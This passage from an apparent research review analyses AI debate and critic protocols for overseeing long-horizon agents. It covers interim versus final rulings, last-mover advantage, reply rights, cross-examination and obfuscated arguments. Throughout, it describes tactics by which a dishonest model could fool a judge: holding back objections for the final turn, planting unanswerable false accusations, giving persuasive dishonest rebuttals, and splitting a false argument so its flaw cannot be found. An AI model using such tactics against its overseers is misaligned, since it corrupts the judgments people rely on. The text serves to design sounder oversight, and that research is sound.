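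The last two columns of the table favour waiting until the end, but they are not conclusive. Finishing two runs takes about twice as much compute as finishing one, and no real judge always picks the better run. Also, unlike in a debate, the critic gave no reasons, the agent could not dispute the warning, and no judge decided whether the warning was justified. A debate could stop some false alarms before they reach the agent.

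Giving reasons did not make interruption safe. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57.0% without a critic. MiniMax's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

A more selective critic may do less harm. In *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, Park, Im and Kwon (2026) call the critic only when the agent seems unsure what to do. Their system calculates two numbers from the probability the agent assigns to each available action. The first measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how evenly the probability is spread over the actions. The second is 1 if the top two actions are nearly tied and 0 otherwise. The system calls the critic when the sum of the two passes a threshold.

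Suppose an agent gives four actions probabilities of 48%, 46%, 3% and 3%. The spread is 0.66, and the near tie between the top two adds 1, so the sum is 1.66. With probabilities of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the top two are far apart, so the sum is just the spread, 0.42. A threshold of 1 would bring in the critic for the first decision but not the second.

On ALFWorld, success rose from 24.6% to 78.3% while the system used about as many tokens as a standard agent without a critic. But the system also fine-tunes the agent on its own successful runs, so the critic alone did not produce that gain. Park and colleagues justify the threshold by assuming that the agent's probabilities accurately reflect which action is correct, so an agent that is confidently wrong gets no critique. When they estimate a critique's value, they also count only the errors it corrects, but Vasudev and colleagues show that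 the correct decisions it spoils can matter more.

### Reasons to rule early, and reasons to wait

Early rulings matter most when errors build on one another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that language models would still make mistakes over a long series of steps even if their plans and knowledge were perfect. Because later steps inherit errors, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) asks whether the work is correct up to a given point instead of judging each step alone. A judge who finds the first bad step quickly can save the effort of building on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that kept a task going for a million steps by dividing it into small parts, detecting errors locally and taking votes. Such a system needs steps that a checker can assess separately, which many real projects lack.

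An agent may also take actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending a payment, publishing private data or deleting the only copy of a file. A judge who rules only at the end can penalise the agent but cannot undo the harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* makes the related point that training an agent with rewards for completing a task can leave run-time checks to catch harmful actions along the way. For irreversible actions, the case for a ruling in advance does not depend on whether interim argument improves accuracy on average.

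Another argument for interim hearings is that a long record overwhelms a weak judge. Khan and colleagues found some support for this. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged debate transcripts, its accuracy fell noticeably after the second round. Short hearings about one stage at a time would give such a judge less to read. However, a good critic can also pick out the important part of a long record at the end. In Michael and colleagues' study, human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, and their judges were still right 84% of the time.

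Developers also want to know which step deserves credit or blame. In a mathematical proof, feedback on each step gives a model much more information than a single mark for the final answer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which step-by-step feedback clearly outperformed outcome-only feedback in mathematical reasoning. Steps are harder to judge in open-ended agent work because there is often no answer key for each one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of methods for making agents reliable, therefore calls it premature to rank debate against step-level feedback for agents in production.

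However, a developer can assign credit to steps without ruling on them as they happen. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) waits until a coding agent has finished and then scores the whole run against a list of criteria, so two failed runs can get different scores if one came closer to the faulty code. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a judge select a segment of the agent's work, then runs fresh continuations in the environment to estimate how much that segment helped. The results of the continuations determine the credit, so the judge only has to pick a promising segment. A debate at the end of the task could make that selection instead, with the critic naming the step it considers decisive.

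Waiting also gives the judge better evidence. A programmer may deliberately break some tests at stage three and repair them at stage five. A critic at stage four can truthfully report that the tests fail, but the judge would be wrong to stop the work. *AdaPRA* (2026) deals with this problem in feedback to data-science agents by stating that the attempt is unfinished and that the comments are "not a verdict". For each issue, the agent must either take the suggested action or explain in a line why it does not apply yet.

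An early ruling might also anchor the judge, who may later defend it instead of reconsidering. We can't determine from the debate experiments how serious this danger is, because in 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% and so had little prior opinion to defend. A judge who has approved six stages already has rulings to defend when the critic argues at stage seven that stage two was wrong.

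Interim hearings also use more compute. If each hearing consists of a critique, a rebuttal and a verdict, ten hearings take 30 model calls, compared with three for a single hearing at the end. Later hearings are longer if the judge has to reread the earlier work.

More hearings also mean more chances to persuade the judge of something false. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a bad step 20% of the time, and the proposer may resubmit it with a new argument after each rejection. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the judge accepts the step within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. In training, a proposer could learn to keep arguing for bad steps instead of correcting them.

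### A ten-stage example

In an invented example, a task has ten stages, and the proposer has a 5% chance of making an error at each stage, independently of the others. The chance of finishing without an error is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The judge rules after every stage and raises a false alarm on 3% of sound stages. If those false alarms are also independent, a sound task has a 0.97¹⁰ chance, or about 74%, of passing all ten rulings, so the judge wrongly interrupts about 26% of sound tasks.

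Whether the hearings are worthwhile depends on how many errors the judge catches and what the proposer does after an interruption. Suppose the judge catches 80% of errors and the proposer then repairs them fully. The rate of uncaught errors falls to 1% per stage, and about 90% of tasks (0.99¹⁰) end without an error. If half of the false alarms on sound tasks also lead the proposer to spoil them, the success rate drops by about 8 percentage points to about 82%, compared with 60% without hearings. This ignores false alarms in tasks that also contained an error.

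If the judge catches only 20% of errors, 4% of stages contain an uncaught error and about 66% of tasks would end without one. The same 8 points of damage lower success to about 59%, slightly worse than having no hearings. Both judges have the same false-alarm rate, but the second catches too few errors to make up for the damage from interruptions.

Real judges probably do not make independent mistakes. The same model reads every stage, often with its earlier rulings in view, and may misjudge the same kind of work each time. Suppose the 3% false-alarm rate comes entirely from a coding style that the judge always flags, and 3% of sound tasks use this style throughout. The judge then interrupts only 3% of sound tasks instead of 26%, but it objects at all ten stages of those tasks. The average is still 0.3 false alarms per task. The proposer may be unable to finish the flagged tasks unless it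 changes its style.

Correlation between the judge's mistakes does more harm when the judge misses errors. Suppose an error from stage three remains visible at stages four and five, and the judge misses it 20% of the time on each reading. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of missing it all three times is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the judge always misses the same 20% of errors and always catches the rest, the chance stays at 20% however many times it looks.

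A mixture of the two is more realistic. Suppose the judge always misses 10% of errors and has an independent one-in-nine chance of missing each of the others on each reading. It still misses 20% of errors on a single reading, but only about 10.1% after three. Almost all of the remaining errors are ones the judge always misses, so further hearings before the same judge will not find them. Training could make this worse by encouraging judge hacking.

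The judge's average accuracy is not enough to predict what ten hearings will achieve, because the judge may miss the same error each time. A designer can measure how often this happens by planting known errors in finished work and having the judge rule on each one at several stages. If the judge keeps missing the same errors, the money would be better spent on a different judge, or on a critic that can demonstrate the error by running the code, than on more hearings.

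### Choosing checkpoints and the force of a ruling

A designer who wants interim argument can set checkpoints in advance or let someone request a hearing. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes bringing in a critic at a set step, at random with a fixed probability at each step, or whenever the agent asks. Its evaluations mostly use the last option, which suits an agent that seeks help but is a poor safeguard against a proposer that benefits from hiding its errors. Park and colleagues' method has a similar weakness because it depends on the agent's own uncertainty.

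A critic-triggered hearing avoids that problem, because the critic reads the work as it appears and chooses when to object. But a critic that earns reward by winning arguments has a reason to object constantly. The designer can limit the number of objections, as Vasudev and colleagues did by limiting interventions to three, or penalize the critic for objections that the judge rejects. Fixed checkpoints make the overhead predictable, but they let the proposer learn when its work will be examined. One sensible combination is to require a hearing before any irreversible action and allow the critic a few objections elsewhere.

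The designer must then decide what a ruling does. An advisory ruling informs the proposer, who may disagree, while a binding ruling stops or changes the work. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) gives examples of binding instructions. In one, the agent receives a critique with a corrected step and must run that step next, and in another it must execute a given piece of code exactly as written. In both cases, the agent then continues the task by itself. The critic works in a copy of the environment, so it can investigate the problem without affecting the real task.

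For all three agents on HotPotQA, undoing the last action did less harm than adding a warning, by roughly two to five percentage points, so these results do not support treating advice as the safer option. On ALFWorld, neither method was consistently better. The differences are small, but the HotPotQA results show that an agent can react badly to advice it is free to ignore. Undoing an action is possible only where the system can restore the earlier state.

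A designer who mainly wants the rulings as training data can withhold them from the agent. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) uses a reviewer that records a verdict on each step of a customer-service agent after the step has run, and never blocks or undoes anything. This removes the risk of disrupting sound work, but also any chance of preventing harm during the task.

Finally, the designer must decide whether later argument can reopen a ruling. Suppose a critic discovers at stage seven that the agent used the wrong customer list at stage three. If the approval of stage three is final, the judge has to let the agent continue with work that everyone now knows is wrong. If either side can reopen any ruling at any time, the proposer can keep resubmitting a rejected step, and the critic can keep attacking an approved one, until the judge makes a mistake.

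It would be reasonable for the judge to reopen a ruling only for evidence it did not have before, such as a failed test or a newly discovered document. It would also help to settle the standard of success before the work begins. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends a task contract that records the intended outcome, the limits on the agent's authority and the evidence required, so that the criteria for acceptance stay the same when the plan changes. If the judge reopens stage three, it must also review stages four to seven, since they may depend on the wrong list. In training, the developer can withhold the reward for every stage until the task ends, so that the proposer does not keep a reward for work the judge later rejects.

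## Setting the order of speech and the right to reply

Whether a hearing comes during a task or at the end, the last speaker before the verdict benefits because nobody can answer that speech. Debate researchers call this the last-mover advantage. A trial judge can allow a further reply, but an AI debate with a fixed number of turns has no remedy unless the designer builds one in.

### How a critic exploits the last word

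Suppose a proposer writes a program that sorts customer records. In the debate that follows, the critic speaks, the proposer replies, and the critic speaks again. The critic notices that the program crashes on an empty list. If it raises this in its first speech, the proposer can try to explain the problem away. If it instead complains about variable names first and saves the crash for its last speech, the judge hears the objection but no reply. A critic rewarded for winning therefore does better to wait, unless the judge distrusts late objections.

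The same tactic works when the program has no fault. The critic can claim in its last speech that empty lists cause a crash, even if the proposer could have replied by pointing to the line that handles them. In both cases, a judge who reads code poorly sees a specific accusation that nobody has answered. If true and false accusations win equally often, training gives the critic no reason to look for real errors.

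The critic doesn't need much confidence in its objection. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Writeup* (2020), a report on debate experiments at OpenAI, that a debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a higher chance of success. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a forum post by a former competitive debater, responds to training runs in which critics held back their most valuable criticism until the final turn.

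Speaking last can help even a debater who cannot lie. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled a debate in which two sides take turns revealing true facts and the judge updates its belief correctly after each one. One side wants the judge's final belief to be high and the other wants it to be low. Their result rests on a standard inequality:

max_x min_y φ(x, y) ≤ min_y max_x φ(x, y)

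Here φ(x, y) is the judge's final belief when the high side reveals x and the low side reveals y. The left-hand expression is the result when the high side goes first, and the right-hand one is the result when it goes second. In an invented example, each side has two facts and may reveal one:

| | Low side reveals C | Low side reveals D |
|---|---|---|
| High side reveals A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High side reveals B | 0.4 | 0.7 |

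If the high side goes first and reveals A, the low side answers with D and belief ends at 0.3, so the high side opens with B instead and belief ends at 0.4. If the low side goes first, it does best to open with D. The high side answers with B, and belief ends at 0.7. The judge makes no mistake in either debate, but its final belief differs by 0.3 depending on which side goes first.

Kovařík and Carey choose the first speaker at random, so neither side can count on the advantage. This makes the debate fair but not necessarily accurate. They prove that the debaters then do equally well by giving any answer between the two values, here 0.4 and 0.7, wherever the truth lies. More turns can solve this in their model. If the right answer depends on at most N facts and each side may reveal N, either side can show the judge all of them and the order no longer matters, though real disputes rarely depend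 on so few facts.

### Giving the proposer a closing turn

The simplest remedy is to let the proposer speak after the critic, which turns AB into ABA. A small model with invented numbers shows what the extra speech can achieve. Suppose the judge upholds any unanswered objection 70% of the time, because it cannot tell true objections from false ones. After a reply, it upholds true objections 65% of the time and false ones 30% of the time:

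| | True objections upheld | False objections upheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Reply | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

The reply accounts for the whole difference in the number of wrong decisions. If 50 of 100 objections are true, a judge who hears no reply makes 50 wrong decisions on average, rejecting 15 true objections and upholding 35 false ones. A judge who hears a reply makes 32.5 on average, rejecting 17.5 true objections and upholding 15 false ones.

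The reply is less useful when most objections are true. It loses 5 points on true objections and gains 40 on false ones, so it reduces total errors only if fewer than eight in nine objections are true. A designer may also consider missing a real error worse than rejecting good work. If true and false objections are equally common, the reply is still worthwhile unless the designer considers a missed error more than eight times as bad.

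In training, the reply also changes what the critic learns. Without it, true and false objections each earn the critic an average reward of 0.70. With it, true objections earn 0.65 and false ones earn 0.30. If the designer then sets a reward of 0.45 for conceding that the work is sound, a critic that knows whether its objection is true will press the true ones and drop the false ones. No single reward for conceding could have this effect without the reply, because both kinds of objection would earn the same amount.

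These figures assume that a proposer with bad work usually replies badly. Suppose instead that some of these proposers give skilful, dishonest replies, after which the judge upholds true objections only 20% of the time. If a share m of replies to true objections are of this kind, the difference in percentage points becomes:

65(1 − m) + 20m − 30 = 35 − 45m

It reaches zero when m is about 78%. At that point, the judge upholds true and false objections equally often, at 30%, so the reply no longer helps. Beyond it, the judge upholds false objections more often than true ones, and its verdicts are misleading. Training pushes the proposer in this direction because it rewards a dishonest reply that works as much as an honest one.

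The difference can also disappear because honest replies fail. For example, the critic may make an obfuscated argument, whose flaw the proposer cannot find with reasonable effort.

A closing turn also gives the proposer the last-mover advantage. The proposer could use its rebuttal to make a new claim, such as that the program has passed a thousand tests, and the critic could not respond. Another critic turn would only return the advantage to the critic. The rules must therefore also limit what the last speaker may say, or let the other side reopen the debate.

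### Which replies should count

A guaranteed reply can make verdicts worse if the judge accepts any reply as a good one. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001), a paper in economic theory, illustrates this with an example in which each of five issues favours one of two sides, and the side with more issues in its favour should win. Each side should win 16 of the 32 possible cases. Neither side can claim an issue that favours the other, but the listener has time to hear only two points.

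Suppose only one side speaks. If the listener accepts any two points as proof, that side wins wrongly in the ten cases where exactly two issues favour it. A better rule sorts the issues into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requires both points to come from the same group. A speaker with three favourable issues can always do this, but a speaker with only two can do it in just four of the ten cases. The listener therefore makes four errors, the fewest possible under any rule for a single speaker.

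Now suppose that one side makes a point and the other side replies with one. The second speaker wins only if its reply is on this list:

| First speaker raises | Replies that win |
|---|---|
| Issue 1 | Issue 2 |
| Issue 2 | Issue 3 or 5 |
| Issue 3 | Issue 4 |
| Issue 4 | Issue 2 or 5 |
| Issue 5 | Issue 1 or 4 |

The number of errors falls to three. The first speaker wins when it should lose if only issues 1 and 2, or only issues 3 and 4, favour it, because its opponent lacks the required reply. It loses when it should win if only issues 1, 3 and 5 favour it, because its opponent can answer any of them with issue 2 or 4. The listener still hears only two points, so the improvement comes from hearing the second from an opponent.

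If the listener accepted any counterpoint as a winning reply, the second speaker would win whenever at least one issue favoured it. The listener would then decide 15 of the 32 cases wrongly, far more than after hearing a single speaker under the better rule. Nobody can lie in this example, so its error counts are weak evidence about real debates. Still, it suggests that the judge's instructions should require a reply to answer the particular objection and should give no credit to a true but irrelevant reply.

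### Making both sides speak at once

If both debaters write their speeches at the same time, neither can adapt their speech to the other's. Barnes and colleagues adopted this rule after running debates between people on physics problems. They worried that speaking either first or last could give a debater an advantage. A dishonest debater who spoke first could give a misleading account of the problem, and the honest debater might then attack that account instead of presenting the right one.

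In one protocol, each debater writes an argument of two to four claims, then writes objections to the other's argument. Each set of claims or objections must fit within 250 characters. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, so the dispute narrows to something the judge can assess. The winner of the final round wins the debate.

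Simultaneous turns remove the advantage of seeing the other side's speech first, but each debater can still save a false accusation for its final speech.

When a single proposer presents work, the critic must see it before it can write a useful first critique, so only later speeches, such as a pair of closing statements, can be simultaneous. Kenton and colleagues used both simultaneous and sequential turns in their 2024 experiments.

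### Banning new arguments in rebuttal

US policy debate, a competition for high-school and college students, deals with the last word by restricting what speakers may say late in the round. Two teams of two argue over a proposal, which the affirmative team supports and the negative team opposes. Each student gives one constructive speech, which may introduce arguments, and one rebuttal, which may only continue arguments that the constructive speeches introduced. The high-school order is:

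| Speech | Team | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First constructive | Affirmative | 8 |
| Second constructive | Negative | 8 |
| Third constructive | Affirmative | 8 |
| Fourth constructive | Negative | 8 |
| First rebuttal | Negative | 5 |
| Second rebuttal | Affirmative | 5 |
| Third rebuttal | Negative | 5 |
| Fourth rebuttal | Affirmative | 5 |

An opponent also questions each constructive speaker for three minutes. The order reverses when the rebuttals begin, so the affirmative team, which has the burden of proof, speaks first and last. In exchange, the negative team gives two speeches in a row in the middle of the round, and the next affirmative speaker has five minutes to answer those 13 minutes of argument. Each team has 26 minutes of speeches in total.

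*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends this combination for AI debate. In the sorting example, the critic would have to mention the empty list in its first speech or lose the right to mention it, and the proposer could not save its claim about a thousand tests for the closing turn.

In the discussion under the post, Ethan Elasky, who wrote *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) with Nakasako and Goyal, suggests a more flexible rule. Each side must present its full case at the start, and after that a debater may add an argument only in direct response to something new from the other side. A critic can then answer a new claim in the proposer's rebuttal but can't attack a step it could have attacked earlier.

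The judge has to enforce either rule, and a weak judge may do this badly. A critic can present an old objection as a response to the latest speech, and the judge must compare several speeches to notice. The designer could instead have a separate model check only whether each point in the last speech has a basis in an earlier one. This is easier than deciding whether each point is correct, though the checking model will also make mistakes.

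A strict ban on late arguments can also exclude correct objections. The critic might find a real error in the program only while reading the proposer's rebuttal, even though the faulty line was there from the start. Ignoring a late argument is fair in a student competition, but in AI oversight it means accepting work that the critic has correctly identified as faulty. It would be better to hear the objection, give the proposer an extra reply and penalize the critic for the delay.

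Debaters also adapt to the ban by raising as many arguments as they can early. Many policy debaters speak at about 300 words a minute to fit more arguments into each speech. A critic that cannot add objections later has the same reason to list twenty weak ones at the start, and a proposer with limited space may leave some unanswered. Capping the number of objections would help more than capping their length, because a model could compress its text to fit more objections within a length limit.

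### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Cross-examination in policy debate is weakened because the person answering knows how the round has gone and can adjust their story. AI debate can avoid this because developers can save a model's state. In the protocol of Barnes and colleagues, a debater may question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a statement, so the copy has no information about what happened afterwards. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gives the example of a debater questioning a copy of its opponent from two moves earlier.

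Barnes and colleagues designed cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. In one example, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. It says that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but 5 may then count twice in the total. If it excludes 5, the claim about two primes is false. Without cross-examination, the dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the latest challenge. With it, the honest debater asks the earlier copy of the dishonest debater what "between" means. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the honest debater can attack the claim about two primes.

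The same method can expose a critic that holds back its objection. After the critic's first speech, the proposer could ask a copy of the critic saved at that point whether the program handles empty lists correctly. If the copy says yes and the critic later claims that it does not, the contradiction counts against the critic. If the copy says no, the proposer learns of the objection in time to answer it. However, the proposer has to guess the right question, and the critic can try to answer evasively.

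Cross-examination doesn't guarantee a reply to the last speech. Under these rules, questioning takes place outside the main debate, and a debater shows the judge a question and answer in place of an argument. A proposer with no turns left can't do this, so the designer must either add a turn or send the judge the relevant answers automatically.

The rules also let a debater repeat a question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it chooses. This could be unfair to an honest model whose answers vary slightly. If the model gives a careless answer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Showing the judge all ten answers would reveal whether the inconsistency was typical.

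Barnes and colleagues were also concerned that, in training, cross-examination rewards a debater for agreeing with its own copies while remaining unpredictable to an opponent, which may be a copy of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but cannot agree on it privately. They suspected that the game has no stable solution, so training might produce erratic behaviour.

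### Charging for another round

A designer can also let a debater give up a small amount of its score for the right to reply. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this a recursion payment, because each new round examines one part of the previous one. At the end of a round, both debaters state whether they will give up the points to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, it loses the points and chooses which part to examine next. If both will, a random draw selects one of them.

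They introduced the payment to stop a dishonest debater from repeatedly returning to the same question. This was possible when a random draw alone decided who chose the next topic, and it could keep the debate from ever reaching a point that the judge could assess. Elasky suggests also using the payment against last-mover advantage. If the critic makes a plainly false accusation in what would have been the last speech, the proposer can give up some reward to explain why it is false.

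The earlier model shows how deducting reward for a reply could work. The proposer's average reward is 0.30 if it leaves an objection unanswered. Before the deduction, replying raises this to 0.70 if the objection is false and to 0.35 if it is true. With a deduction of 0.10, the proposer gains by replying to a false objection but loses by replying to a true one. The judge can therefore use the proposer's decision to reply as evidence about whether the objection is true, even before seeing the reply.

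Once the judge learns this, the fee for contesting an objection has to rise. If the judge treats every refusal to contest as an admission, a proposer that refuses gets nothing. It will then accept a fee of up to 0.35 to contest a true objection and up to 0.70 to contest a false one, so only a fee between those figures leads it to contest false objections but not true ones. At a fee of 0.40, an honest proposer wins 0.70 on average but keeps just 0.30, so a false objection still does it a lot of harm.

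Refunding the price when a proposer wins would help separate honest proposers from dishonest ones. With a refundable price of 0.55, a proposer answering a false objection pays only in the 30% of cases it loses, and keeps about 0.54 on average. A proposer answering a true objection pays in 65% of cases and ends slightly below zero on average, so it should still decline to reply. But if dishonest replies work as often as honest ones, both proposers expect the same return and no price can separate them.

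Either debater can pay for another round, unlike a closing turn reserved for one side, so the critic can also respond to the proposer's last speech. The debate ends when neither debater expects another round to be worth the payment. This resembles the stopping rule in the 2018 proposal, but the payment discourages debaters from continuing just to delay defeat. Debaters must also estimate how another round would change the verdict, which untrained models may do poorly.

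### What researchers take from human debating

Two former competitive debaters who have experimented with AI debate replied in the discussion under *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*. David Africa, who won and later judged major parliamentary debating tournaments, argues that human formats are more useful for learning how AI debate can fail than how to make it work. For example, human debaters learn to speak very fast and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward these habits. He has seen something similar in his own AI experiments.

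Elasky agrees, writing that heavily contested formats, including policy debate, have become games with hardly any fixed rules beyond the two sides, the speaking times and the resolution, and that debaters often avoid debating the resolution. If decades of competition can erode rules that people understand well, a designer should expect training to expose weaknesses in an AI protocol too.

He also sees a theoretical limit to requiring a complete case at the start, as human debaters present in their opening speeches. Much of the theory of AI debate concerns arguments too large for anyone to write out, so the debaters explore only the disputed branches. Requiring a complete case restricts debate to arguments short enough to state in full. Barnes accepted the same limit in a comment on the 2020 work, but she expected practical debates to look much like this anyway.

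Africa's other objection is that extra roles and rules make self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, harder to analyse and may weaken it, so each addition needs a good justification. The post's writer responds that researchers should test the stricter formats alongside a simple one. That seems right for the ban on new arguments, which is easy to add and addresses a failure that has already appeared in training. The case for copying the full eight-speech order is much weaker.

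### Whether judges favour the first or second speaker

Even if both speeches are equally good, the last speaker in an AI debate may benefit from recency, as in the mock trials. Carro and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that sequential debates favoured the second speaker. They used subjective questions, so their result shows a bias in the verdicts but not how much that bias would reduce accuracy on questions with right answers.

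In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) found the opposite bias in groups that vote. Each group had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. Xu and colleagues tested ten pairs of models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured influence using only the questions where the two sides had disagreed beforehand and the group adopted one side's answer.

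| | Stronger model speaks first | Stronger model speaks last |
|---|---|---|
| Group adopts the stronger model's answer | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Group's final accuracy | 68.8% | 66.4% |

This result probably does not carry over to judged debate. The first speaker in a voting group can win by persuading the other speakers, who then vote for its answer, but the critic in a judged debate has no vote and is rewarded for disagreeing. Xu and colleagues' other findings support this explanation. When they prompted the stronger model to be less agreeable and had it speak last, its influence rose by 9.6 percentage points and the group's accuracy rose by 1.6.

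They also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who gathered the models' views independently and then changed only the order in which other models read them. Later views had more influence. A judge who reads a finished transcript is in a similar position, so this experiment is more relevant to judged debate, although its readers were members of the group.

The critic could still introduce first-speaker bias into a judged debate. Africa reports that AI debaters tend to be too eager to agree, and an agreeable critic may accept the proposer's account before looking for errors. A designer can reduce this risk by having the critic solve the problem before it reads the proposed solution.

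The designer can measure how much reading order affects the judge by collecting simultaneous closing statements and showing them to the judge in both orders. The statements stay the same, so a consistent shift towards whichever comes second must come from the judge. Averaging the two verdicts removes most of that bias but requires a second judge call. It doesn't correct a false accusation in either statement, which still needs a reply.

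## Making sure an honest reply is possible

A right to reply does not help a debater who cannot work out what to say. The examples so far have assumed that an honest proposer can point to the line of code that handles the empty list, or that an honest critic can name the step that fails. But for some false arguments, both debaters know that there is an error and neither could find it in any realistic amount of time.

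Most work on this problem comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory and communication different problems require. This work starts from an argument for long debates that holds only if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Why more turns should help

Irving and colleagues analysed debate mathematically by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power and asked which yes-or-no questions the judge would answer correctly if both debaters played perfectly.

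Without a debate, the judge can answer the questions in the class P, which are those a program can solve by itself in polynomial time. If the proposer makes one statement, the judge can also answer the questions in NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, such as a completed sudoku. If the critic may then reply, the proposer needs a statement that survives every possible reply, and the class is called Σ₂P. A chess player asks a question of this form when looking for a move that wins a piece whatever the opponent does next. Each further turn adds another layer:

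| Turns before the verdict | The answer is "yes" if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the judge accepts the claim unaided | P |
| 1 | there is a statement x that makes the judge accept | NP |
| 2 | there is an x such that, for every reply y, the judge accepts | Σ₂P |
| 3 | there is an x such that, for every y, there is an answer z that makes the judge accept | Σ₃P |
| Up to a fixed power of the question's length | the same pattern continues | PSPACE |

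PSPACE contains every question that a program can answer with polynomial memory, even if the program needs exponential time. One example is finding the winner of a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. A debate with one full statement from each side can settle only questions in Σ₂P. Most researchers believe this class is much smaller than PSPACE, though nobody has proved that the two differ.

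Counting prime numbers shows how the extra turns help. Suppose the proposer states how many primes there are below 2^1000 and how many lie in the lower half of that range, which fixes the number in the upper half by subtraction. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false. The critic chooses a half with a false count, the proposer splits it again, and after about 1,000 rounds they reach a single number. The judge only has to do some subtraction and test whether that number is prime.

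The critic's part is much harder than the judge's. In every round the critic must identify which half is false, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^500 steps. That is possible for a critic with unlimited computing power but not for any real model. Irving and colleagues called their result an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

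### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2020, Barnes called the resulting failure the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number x that is the product of two secret primes. Suppose each prime is about 300 digits long. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows both debaters that x is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors.

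A dishonest proposer claims that x is prime. If x had factors, one of them would be no larger than the square root of x, so the proposer splits the numbers up to the square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, and the critic must say which one to refute the argument. A critic that could do this round after round could break RSA encryption.

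Apart from what it can infer from the length of the primes, the critic can only guess, with about one chance in ten of being right each time. The proposer then splits the chosen interval into ten again. The probability of three correct guesses in a row is about 1 in 1,000, and it takes about 300 rounds to get down to a single number. The dishonest proposer's work is never difficult, because it only divides intervals. The 2018 proposal needs lying to be harder than refuting a lie, but here it is easier.

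Extra rebuttal turns don't solve this, because each one lets the proposer divide the argument again and makes the critic guess again. A recursion payment for each extra round would just penalize the critic for guessing.

The judge cannot rely on a critic's claim that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. In this example, the critic could show the judge the Miller–Rabin result instead, but such a shortcut may not exist when the dispute is about a large program or a long research report. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation arose without prompting in Barnes's earlier experiments, and they suspect debaters will tend towards it in some settings.

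### Writing out the whole argument

One fix is to ban arguments that nobody can read in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which the proposer reasons in steps small enough for a person to check. In the simplest one, the proposer writes down the whole argument, the critic names one step it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

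The dishonest proposer in the factoring example could no longer use its trick, because a complete argument would have to rule out about 10^300 possible factors one by one. The critic can read all of any argument that is short enough for the proposer to write, so it doesn't need special insight to find the flaw. The proposer doesn't need a rebuttal turn, because the judge can settle the disputed step directly.

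The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, and can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. If human judgments are consistent, the judge needs only a fixed number of them, however long the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. The critic would read the whole contract, and a person only the disputed passage.

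Real people often disagree, so a second protocol has the proposer state, for each step, the probability that a person would agree with it. For example, a model reviewing studies of caffeine and learning might exclude one study and say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the critic objects, human raters examine that study. The proposer wins if the proportion who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise the critic wins.

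When the outcome of a step is uncertain, both debaters contribute to a random number that decides how the argument continues. This stops a dishonest proposer from choosing a series of outcomes that are each plausible but very unlikely to occur together. The 2018 proposal had no general defense against this tactic.

The second protocol also assumes that small errors in the stated probabilities do not grow too much. If every probability is off by less than δ, the probability of the final answer must be off by less than Kδ, where K is a fixed number. The number of human judgments needed grows with K² and does not depend on the length of the argument.

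The number of judgments is fixed, but it can still be very large. For K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, because the judge has to detect a difference of 1 in 600 between the stated and actual probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these constants to make the proof work. A practical version would need far fewer judgments if it allowed larger errors.

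The more serious limitation is the length of the written argument. A coding model would have to document its work thoroughly enough to answer every plausible objection in advance. The 2018 design avoided this because the debaters explored only the disputed branch. The next two protocols are meant to recover that advantage.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

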